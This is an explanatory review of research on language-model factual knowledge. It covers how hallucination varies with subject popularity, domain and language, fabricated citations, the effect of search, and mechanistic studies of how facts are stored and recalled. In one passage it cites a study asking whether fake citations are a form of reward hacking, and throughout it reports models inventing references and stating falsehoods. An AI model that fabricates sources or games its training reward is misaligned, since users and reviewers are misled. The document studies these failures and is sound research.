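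Language models do worse on questions about obscure things, even though these questions are, if anything, easier for anyone who has the relevant text. Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people did on Natural Questions when they could see the relevant Wikipedia text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and models given the right paragraph showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that this is because questions about rare things tend to ask for simple facts and the Wikipedia pages are shorter.

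The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a public collection of web text. They then took 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had had few, so there was little accuracy to lose. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, but that seems too small a handicap to explain the large drop.

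This is much better evidence than a correlation, but outsiders can't obtain it for the leading commercial models because their developers keep the training data secret. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests 32 models on 1,094 questions about long-tail knowledge, has to count facts in a public corpus as a stand-in for each model's training data, so it treats its findings about exposure as associations.

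### Popular and obscure entities

Another approach is to sort questions by how well known their subjects are. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic research and general subjects from Wikipedia. They ranked entities by popularity, measured by votes or views where available and otherwise by the number of recorded facts or works, and divided each ranking into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. For films, the most popular group contained 767 titles and the least popular contained 7.5 million. The researchers used the same question templates for all three groups and told models to answer "unsure" if they weren't confident.

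Sun and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. The table also gives wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. All figures are percentages.

| Popularity of the subject | GPT-4: right | wrong | wrong, as share of not right | Llama 2 (70B): right | wrong | wrong, as share of not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
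| High | 40.3 | 23.3 | 39 | 16.2 | 30.3 | 36 |
| Middle | 33.4 | 19.7 | 30 | 13.2 | 33.0 | 38 |
| Low | 19.0 | 15.9 | 20 | 6.1 | 38.6 | 41 |

Llama 2 and GPT-4 both knew much less about obscure subjects, but only Llama 2 gave more wrong answers about them. GPT-4 gave fewer because it said "unsure" more often. Thin coverage reduces what a model can get right, but it doesn't determine whether the model states a falsehood or admits ignorance.

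A false answer about a niche subject can come from a better-known one. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk. The right answer is Stuart Woods, but Palahniuk wrote a much better-known novel with the same title a few years later. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues that describes this as a regular pattern, in which popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge.

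A model can know some facts about an entity better than others, however well known the entity is. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, estimates the difficulty of each question from page views, links, the length of the Wikipedia article and similar statistics, and adjusts for the type of entity and the kind of fact. Texts often describe fictional characters at length but mention paintings only briefly, and an album's artist is usually better documented than its label.

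Some of the newest models still do better on well-known subjects. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) gave models only the titles of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and tested whether they recognised the papers. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 10 of the 15 papers that the conference had picked for talks, but only 18 of the other 45, which were posters, rejections and withdrawals. It named a first author for 27 of the papers, all correctly. It recognised none of 20 invented titles.

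GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra recognised none of the 60 real titles. Their training data may have contained less about these papers, or they may claim to recognise a paper only when their confidence is very high. A recognition test alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Accuracy by profession

Jackson and colleagues designed *AA-Omniscience* to compare knowledge across subjects that matter at work. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous or overly easy ones. A typical question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models have no search tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main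 score is right answers minus wrong ones.

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, both at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, or about 39 and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 36%, but it gave only about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions.

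No model led in every subject. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A weaker model could still be strong in one subject. Grok 4 Fast, for example, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science.

These results don't show whether models know less about law than about health. Jackson and colleagues scale the scores within each domain, from the worst model to the best, so a score only shows how a model compares with the others in that domain. Even unscaled scores would be hard to compare across domains, because the difficulty filter removes questions that models at the time could answer easily. If models knew one domain especially well, the filter would remove more of its easy questions, and the domain would look harder than it is.

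Artificial Analysis launched the current version of the test in October 2026, after removing questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 still answers 79% correctly, twice the best accuracy of a year earlier. Training on leaked questions is unlikely to explain this, because 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the published questions than on the private ones.

This is hard to reconcile with a pessimistic forecast by Kandpal and colleagues. They plotted BLOOM's accuracy on rare facts against the logarithm of its size and got almost a straight line. Extending the line, they estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion weights ($10^{18}$) to match people who had the text, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as a quadrillion. At one byte per weight, a quintillion weights would fill a million terabytes. They also doubted that more varied data would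 help much, because largely the same facts were common in five separately collected datasets.

The two tests use different questions, so the comparison is loose. But accuracy on expert questions has doubled without anyone building a model with a quintillion weights. The forecast assumed that future models would learn as inefficiently as BLOOM did. Kandpal and colleagues themselves suggested training on the same text more than once as one way around this.

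A model's size still matters a great deal for recalling rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses a model's recall of rare facts to estimate its number of weights when the developer won't disclose it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites earlier studies in which larger models still did much worse on rare knowledge than on common knowledge. Among the models with public weights in *AA-Omniscience*, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

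### Longer answers with sources

Most users want more than a date or a number. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models on open-ended questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and code. Each conversation had three turns, and models had to cite sources for their factual claims. A second model looked up the cited sources, in full where possible, and checked whether each source existed as cited and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

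This standard is stricter than checking whether a statement is true, since a true statement with the wrong source also fails. For code, the researchers instead counted answers that contained any invented package, import or function. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed, or of answers for code.

| | Law | Research | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
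| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

Without search, both models did far better in law than in medicine or research. Many of the legal questions came from bar exams or resembled them, so doing well on them doesn't demonstrate a good knowledge of law. One, a standard textbook hearsay problem, is whether a witness may testify about what a defendant said the night before a crime. The medical questions came from particular guidelines, so answering them without search required recalling the contents of a specific document.

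Coverage varies as much within a profession as between professions. Badhe and colleagues report that models can do well on bar exams while inventing answers about local statutes, lower-court procedure and rarely cited cases. In medicine, models handle common conditions well, but in one study they cite, open models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the patient's symptoms.

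For well-documented subjects, hallucination can be rare even without search. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 models' hallucination rate could be as low as about 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers on such subjects. These models, like those in the table, are from 2025, so current ones probably do better on both tests.

### Invented references

A made-up reference is an especially clear kind of hallucination, because anyone can check whether a paper exists. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and tried to find all 636 works the models cited. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%.

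Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested whether a topic's coverage affects citation fabrication within a single field. In June 2025, they asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders. Major depressive disorder is well known and heavily studied, binge eating disorder less so, and body dysmorphic disorder least of all. For each disorder, they requested a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments, each with at least 20 references.

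GPT-4o invented 4 of 68 references (6%) for depression, 17 of 60 (28%) for binge eating disorder and 14 of 48 (29%) for body dysmorphic disorder. Among the references to real works, about 64% were free of errors for depression, 60% for binge eating disorder and only 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. Many of the invented references looked convincing. Of the 33 invented references with a digital identifier, 21 linked to a real but unrelated article.

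The specialised review of binge eating disorder had the highest share of invented references of the six, at 46%, against 17% in the general overview. The request for 20 references may be part of the reason. Researchers had run only about a dozen trials of digital treatments for binge eating disorder, compared with more than 100 for depression, so the model had much less to draw on. For body dysmorphic disorder, though, the specialised review had a somewhat lower share of invented references than the overview, and GPT-4o supplied only 17 references.

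The comparison between disorders fits the document counts well, but it rests on six generated texts. References in the same text aren't independent, since a model that has invented one may be more likely to invent the next. The study's statistical tests treat them as independent, so they probably overstate how certain the differences are.

Since then, invented references have largely disappeared from the best models' answers. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They class 44% of the findings, including the one on invented references, as expired, meaning that by September 2026 the effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less. Recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references when given Walters and Wilder's prompts,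 though some other models still did.

This fits Kalai and Vempala's view that invented references are not statistically inevitable. But the prompts that Queen and Zou repeated concern broad, well-covered subjects, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes and the original purpose of Stonehenge. They are weaker evidence of how models would handle a review of digital treatments for a little-studied disorder. In the same project, hallucinations in niche domains and invented software packages have declined but not disappeared. The gap between well-covered and niche subjects therefore probably remains, even though the problem that made it well known has gone.

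Some models also answer when they should decline. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) studied legal and academic references from open models with 8 to 70 billion weights and found that the models almost never declined. It warns against applying this finding to frontier models, which other work suggests are much more willing to decline.

Older fabricated references remain in the scholarly record. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone. They were most common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small teams and early-career authors. They also tended to credit scholars who were already prominent. As with the answer about *Choke*, the models may have filled a gap with the names they had seen most often.

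### Languages and regions

Text on the web is also unevenly spread across languages. Badhe and colleagues report that performance falls sharply in languages with little text, including Amharic and Sepedi. The software that cuts text into tokens also contributes to the problem. It is usually optimised for English, so it breaks words in other languages into many small pieces, and the model learns less from each. People often type Indian languages in Latin letters, and models do consistently worse on these messages than on the same languages in their own scripts, even when they seem to have understood what the user wants.

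Models' accuracy varies with the region a question is about, even when all the questions are in English. In one benchmark that Badhe and colleagues describe, models ranked the popularity of holidays accurately for the United States but much less accurately for parts of sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. There is a similar gap for history, because some communities digitised their records late or only in part.

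Less coverage doesn't always lead to more falsehoods here, either. One of the older findings Queen and Zou retested was that models gave more non-answers in Arabic than in English. Non-answers are unhelpful, but they aren't hallucinations. The difference between the two languages has since faded.

The size of the remaining gap is uncertain. Much of the research that Badhe and colleagues survey concerns models that developers have since replaced. *AA-Omniscience* doesn't help because all its questions are in English and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries. Kandpal and colleagues counted only English documents and did not test whether a model can answer in English using a fact it learned from text in another language.

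### Three explanations for a domain gap

A model may give more false answers in one domain than in another because it has seen fewer relevant documents, because the questions are harder, or because it is less willing to decline. A little arithmetic helps to separate them. Let $a$ be accuracy and $h$ the hallucination rate among questions not answered correctly. The share of all questions that it answers wrongly is then

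$$w = (1 - a)\,h$$

Missing documents and harder questions lower $a$, while declining less often raises $h$. In Sun and colleagues' results on academic questions, GPT-4 and Llama 2 had similarly low accuracy, at 10.0% and 9.8%. But GPT-4 gave wrong answers to 6.8% of the questions and Llama 2 to 41.0%, so their hallucination rates were about 8% and 45%. Nearly all of the difference in wrong answers came from how often each model declined to answer.

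The same effect can lead a model to give more wrong answers about subjects it knows better. GPT-4 knew far more about films than about academic subjects, with 41.7% of answers right against 10.0%. Yet it also gave more wrong answers about films (15.5% against 6.8%), because it declined to answer much less often. Counting only the wrong answers would suggest that it knew less about films.

One can test whether errors come from missing knowledge or hard questions by giving the model the relevant text and seeing whether the errors disappear. When Kandpal and colleagues did this, accuracy rose most on rare subjects, so missing knowledge was the main problem there. *HalluHard* provides a rougher version of this test by comparing models with and without search. Without search, Claude Opus 4.5's failure rates in law, research and medicine ranged from 44.8% to 85.6%, but with search they were all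 between 29% and 33%. For GPT-5.2, the range narrowed from about 42 percentage points to 17. Access to the text accounted for most of the gap between domains, at least under a standard that requires a supporting source.

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment to test whether hallucination depends on the domain itself. They asked models 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research and science. For art and research, they used the same templates to ask about obscure real items, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries, and about invented ones. They found no clear differences between domains. The models gave many more false answers about the obscure items than about the invented ones, which they often declined to discuss.

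Fan and colleagues suggest that this happens because an invented painting's title never appears in the training data, whereas an obscure real one appears a few times. Those few mentions may make the painting seem familiar without supplying the answer, and a guess has some chance of being right. If so, thin coverage can be worse than none, because it lowers both accuracy and the model's willingness to decline.

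In medicine, the difficulty of a question seems to matter more than how well its subject is covered. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on seven medical tasks. Prompting the models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Physicians who reviewed the remaining errors attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than missing knowledge. Models trained specifically on medical text gave a median of 51.3% of responses free of hallucination, compared with 76.6% for general models.

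This doesn't contradict the document counts, because Kim and colleagues count illogical answers as hallucinations, and several of their tasks require reasoning. A model can have every relevant fact about a patient and still get the order of events wrong. But the specialised models' poor results suggest that adding text from a domain doesn't guarantee reliability in it, though the two groups of models may also differ in size and general ability.

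### When search helps

Search largely replaces the need to have memorised a fact, so it helps most with subjects that have little coverage. Kandpal and colleagues gave models the three Wikipedia passages that a standard keyword method ranked as the best matches for each question. Accuracy rose for both common and rare subjects, but most for rare ones. The keyword method was slightly less likely to find the right passage for a rare fact, so a small effect of coverage remained.

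Short questions with one documented answer are close to solved for models with modern tools. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, a score that can't go much higher because about 3% of the test's questions or answers are probably faulty.

Longer answers are harder because models find sources more easily than they use them correctly. On *HalluHard*'s research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share of claims unsupported by the cited source fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of unsupported claims fell further, from 83.9% to 29.5%.

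Fan and colleagues' explanation is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results, so the models may have relied on titles and summaries. GPT-5.2 tended to find research papers, while Claude more often cited encyclopedic pages, which it could read. If they are right, part of the problem was technical, and models that can open the files should do better.

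Search helped less in law. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate fell from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2's rose by about two points, which could be chance. When a question requires applying a familiar rule to new facts, looking up the rule may add little. In code, search halved GPT-5.2's failure rate but didn't improve Claude's. This difference is harder to explain, though Claude may not have checked the lists of package functions available through search.

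Tools built for research can also find real sources but report them inaccurately. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared Claude, Codex and Google's NotebookLM on a body of 102 articles. Every article the tools named in the five scored searches and in their written reviews was real. One NotebookLM search, which the study excluded from scoring, returned a nonexistent article with the identifier of an unrelated paper. NotebookLM also altered seven quotations, which a reader would have missed by checking only that the cited articles existed.

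A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues point out that it has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can write a good query, so it can search badly on the subjects where it most needs help. It also has to recognise when it needs to search. Poorly calibrated models sometimes look up facts they could have recalled and answer from memory when they should search.

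## How facts are stored and why recall fails

A model can get a fact wrong even when that fact appears many times in its training data. Tracing how the network completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" helps explain why.

### From a name to an answer

Today's language models are mostly transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, then

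$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text. $m$ comes from a feed-forward layer (often called an MLP), which works on one position at a time. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, and only attention can carry information from "Beats Music" to that position.

In the early layers, attention gathers the pieces of the company's name at its last token, and feed-forward layers add things the model associates with the company. Meanwhile, the vector at the end of the prompt comes to encode that the sentence calls for an owner. In the upper layers, attention selects "Apple" from the associations and copies it to the end of the prompt. The model then converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*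 (2026) gives an idealised example in which a feed-forward layer combines two names into a single "Michael Jordan" signal, and the weights leading out of it hold the facts about him.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found evidence for the role of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. They recorded all the model's internal vectors as it processed prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran each prompt again with random noise added to the subject's name. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), such noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. Meng and colleagues then kept the noise but restored one original vector at a time, and measured how much of the correct word's probability came back.

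Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

ROME, a method for rewriting individual facts in a model, treats a weight matrix $W$ in a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. A vector $k$ that represents the subject goes in, and $Wk$, which represents what the model associates with the subject, comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, for example, ROME changes $W$ so that the Space Needle's vector leads to "Paris" instead of "Seattle", while disturbing other entries as little as possible. In a test on 10,000 records, edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

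Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information moves through a model when it recalls a fact. They stopped the last position from drawing on chosen earlier positions for a few layers at a time. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%, which fits the idea that information about the kind of answer needed reaches the last position first.

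By the time attention draws on the subject's vector, close to half of the vector's top 50 tokens are words related to the subject. For Iron Man they include "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. Attention then helps select the answer. In 68% of the prompts, at least one attention layer's contribution had the eventual answer as its top token, although that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector.

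According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a model produces a factual answer by adding up several separate contributions. When the prompt is "[athlete] plays the sport of", some attention heads (the units that work side by side in an attention layer) respond mainly to the athlete and add facts about them, including irrelevant ones. Other heads respond mainly to "plays the sport of" and add many sports without favouring the right one. The right sport gets support from both. This may help explain why wrong answers are so plausible, because even a model that has learned nothing about the athlete still raises the probability of sports.

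### Disputes about where facts are

Hase and colleagues tested 652 facts in GPT-J and found that edits did not work better at the layers where tracing located a fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Editing layer 6 worked for almost every fact, including facts that tracing placed elsewhere. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a fact was originally stored, since an edit made in one place can override a fact stored in another.

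Where facts are stored also differs between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and found that early feed-forward layers matter most in GPT and LLaMA models. Early attention layers matter more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The older pattern still holds in some newer models, such as Gemma-2-2B, on which *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing results.

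Feed-forward layers may not be necessary for storing facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models without these layers could store nearly as much after enough training. Geva and colleagues also found that attention heads held the link between subject and answer in 30–39% of the cases where attention extracted the answer. The sequence from name to associations to selected answer has good support, at least in the models whose internals researchers have examined, but each fact may not be stored in one place.

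Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models answered correctly. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises work by Yu and colleagues on wrong answers, which found failures at two points on the same path. The lower feed-forward layers may add too little information about the subject, or attention in the upper layers may select the wrong association.

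### Limited space

A language model's weights can store only a limited amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the limit by training models on invented biographies, whose information content they could calculate. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. There were 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 equally likely birth dates, so each carried $\log_2 67{,}200 \approx 16$ bits. After training on each fact about 1,000 times, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per weight.

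At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits. This is enough for about 870 million birth dates, if the model stores nothing else and we ignore the bits needed to record whose they are. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

Real training falls well short of these conditions. When models saw each fact only 100 times, capacity fell to 1 bit per weight. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. Starting each useful passage with a marker, similar to the name of its source website, reduced this loss to a factor of two, apparently because the models learned which sources were worth storing.

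Other estimates vary. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random strings and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on another family of transformers and got about 0.8. These figures measure what particular training runs achieved, so they don't set a limit for all models. Reproducing a random string is also a different task from answering questions about a person. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

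Limited memory can also make a model accept falsehoods. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) considers a model that only has to recognise the facts on a finite list and reject everything else. If only a tiny fraction of plausible statements are true, a model with too little memory will tend to accept many false ones. A program that saves memory by storing a short fingerprint of each fact has the same weakness, because some falsehoods will match a stored fingerprint by chance.

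Facts also interfere with one another. A network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Badhe and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this interference affects rare features most, because common ones occupy the directions with the least overlap.

### One direction or one wording

Language models trained on "A is B" often can't get from B back to A, a failure known as the "reversal curse", which Berglund and colleagues documented in 2024. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: a model may correctly say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

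Models may fail to recall a fact in reverse because they add associations when they read the subject's name. Training on text that always mentions Oasis before the Boardwalk would then teach a model to add "Boardwalk" when it reads "Oasis", but not the reverse.

In tests by Calderon and colleagues, 12 of 13 models did worse on reversed questions, even for facts the tests showed they knew. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of those facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With multiple-choice questions, the disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the models did better in reverse. The researchers conclude that models store the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. That conclusion may be too strong, because a multiple-choice question includes the answer among its options, so a model can start from the answer and use the direction it learned.

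Language models also need varied wording in their training data to acquire usable knowledge, as Allen-Zhu and Li showed in work described in *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025). Without it, a model may memorise the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" but be unable to use the fact in another context.

For facts from Wikipedia, the wording of the question seems to matter much less. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to the source with more natural versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Most of these facts probably appear in several wordings in the training data of strong models.

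### Stronger associations

A more common association can override a fact the model has learned, a problem researchers call knowledge overshadowing. This seems to have happened when GPT-4 answered a question about *Choke* incorrectly by naming the author of a better-known novel with the same title. Training encourages such errors because, as Badhe and colleagues point out, a model can often lower its penalty by predicting a common continuation instead of the rare true one. For example, it might describe someone born in 18th-century France as a peasant.

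*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls errors of this kind "semantic illusions", in which the answer fits the surrounding words but conflicts with the facts, and the model doesn't reconsider it. It reserves "confabulation" for cases in which the model lacks the relevant memory or can't access it. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that errors from strong associations resemble genuine recall inside the model, since both rely on strong statistical links in the weights.

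Misleading text in the prompt can also override facts the model has stored. Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, put ten sample questions and answers before each real question. LLaMA-65B got 52% of the real questions right when the sample answers were correct, but only 29% when they were replaced with false answers of the right type, such as the wrong branch of the military for a named soldier. Most of the drop in accuracy came from samples that contradicted something the model knew.

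### How knowledge forms during training

Zucchet and colleagues tracked how a small transformer learned facts from the start of training. They trained it on biographies of invented people and tested it on sentences whose wording it had not seen for the person in question, so it could not rely on memorised sentences.

The model first learned general statistics, such as how often each birthplace occurs. Its performance then stopped improving for a long time, at the level expected of a model that has these statistics but no information about any individual. It began to connect people with their own details only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

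During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns that recall depends on. When the researchers restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed this stage, the plateau disappeared. This also supports the account of recall, since the model needs these patterns before it can learn many facts.

Uneven data shortened the plateau, because the model could develop its attention patterns on people who appeared often. But it then learned more slowly about those who appeared rarely. Training on a small group of people first and then on everyone left the model with more knowledge at the end.

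As soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in its training data. It was less confident about them than about people it had seen, but far more confident than it should have been.

This goes beyond what the theorems about calibrated models predict. A calibrated model would assign equal probability to the possible dates for a stranger's birthday, but the model that Zucchet and colleagues trained assigned higher probability to particular wrong answers without any evidence for them. A plausible explanation is that a lookup in a neural network always returns something, even for an unfamiliar name. The name partly resembles familiar ones, and the feed-forward layers add whatever associations the resemblance activates. The model had only 44 million weights (not counting its vocabulary table), so the experiment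 doesn't show how overconfident a large model would be.

Within the first few hundred steps of further training on new people, the model lost much of its knowledge of the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. Its attention patterns barely changed, so the loss probably came from new associations overwriting old ones in the feed-forward layers.

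### Facts a model holds but does not produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether models hold more facts than they express. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They scored every answer twice, once using the model's output probabilities and once using a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal vectors whether an answer is right. To measure knowledge, they paired each right answer with each wrong one and counted how often the right answer scored higher.

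The probe revealed on average 40% more knowledge than any score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 tries, but when the researchers added it to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one. However, recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing it, and the researchers had trained the probe on about 2,000 similar questions. The result shows that the vectors contain useful information about the answer, but not that the model can readily produce it.

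Calderon and colleagues studied models only through their responses, so they could test commercial ones. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected eight responses to every prompt from each of 13 models. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually supplied it when given the original passage, cut off just before the answer, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed after it. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered four questions about it correctly without the passage, two in each direction. "Usually" means in more than half of the responses that were clearly right or wrong.

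Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they didn't reason first. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion weights cut the share of missing facts from 85% to 23%, but a growing share of the remaining errors came from facts the model had encoded but couldn't recall.

Gemini 3 Pro's results show how much this matters for obscure subjects. The table compares the percentages for facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

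| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5 | 94.5 |
| Of these, recalled without reasoning | 84.6 | 63.3 |
| Of these, recalled with reasoning | 95.9 | 83.4 |

Out of 100 facts from the least-viewed pages, the model lacked five or six and held about 35 others that it couldn't recall directly, so its failures on obscure facts were mostly failures of retrieval. Retrieval accounted for a smaller share of the failures in small models such as Gemma 3 4B, which lacked many more of the obscure facts.

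The standard for encoding a fact is deliberately easier to meet than the standard for knowing it, which widens the gap between the two. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, but it doesn't count as known if the model fails even one of four questions. A model that can answer about Oasis but not about the Boardwalk is therefore counted as failing to recall the fact. The original passage of about 100 words might also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to remove guessable answers. Developers probably give Wikipedia special weight in training, so the share of encoded facts must be much lower for facts that appeared once in a local newspaper.

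### What reasoning recovers

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, this recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those they hadn't encoded. The difference would probably be smaller if reasoning mainly helped with guessing. For GPT-5, reasoning also reduced the disadvantage of reversed questions from nine percentage points to two. The strongest models still couldn't recall 11–12% of the facts.

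Reasoning helps models answer even questions that involve no steps of logic, such as where a band first played. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two causes in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. One is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think" helped less, and so did very long repetitions.

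The other cause is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash got the tenth king of Nepal wrong. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. To check that the list was helping, the researchers extracted the facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model again answered correctly, whereas meaningless text of similar length didn't help. The same pattern held across both sets of questions.

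A model can also make up the related facts. On one set of questions, reasoning chains whose facts were all correct led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains for the same question and found a smaller gap. Keeping only the chains with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to an estimated 31.3%. But the researchers identified those chains with a checker that could search the web, and anyone with such a checker could often look up the answer directly.

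### Ignorance and failed recall

A model can hallucinate because it never learned the answer, as with a birthday that never appeared in its training data, or because it fails to recall a fact it has stored. On the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, failed recall accounts for over 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and for an even larger share in stronger models. Fewer than 5% of responses were unattempted, only partly right or impossible to grade, so most of these failures produced a definite wrong answer.

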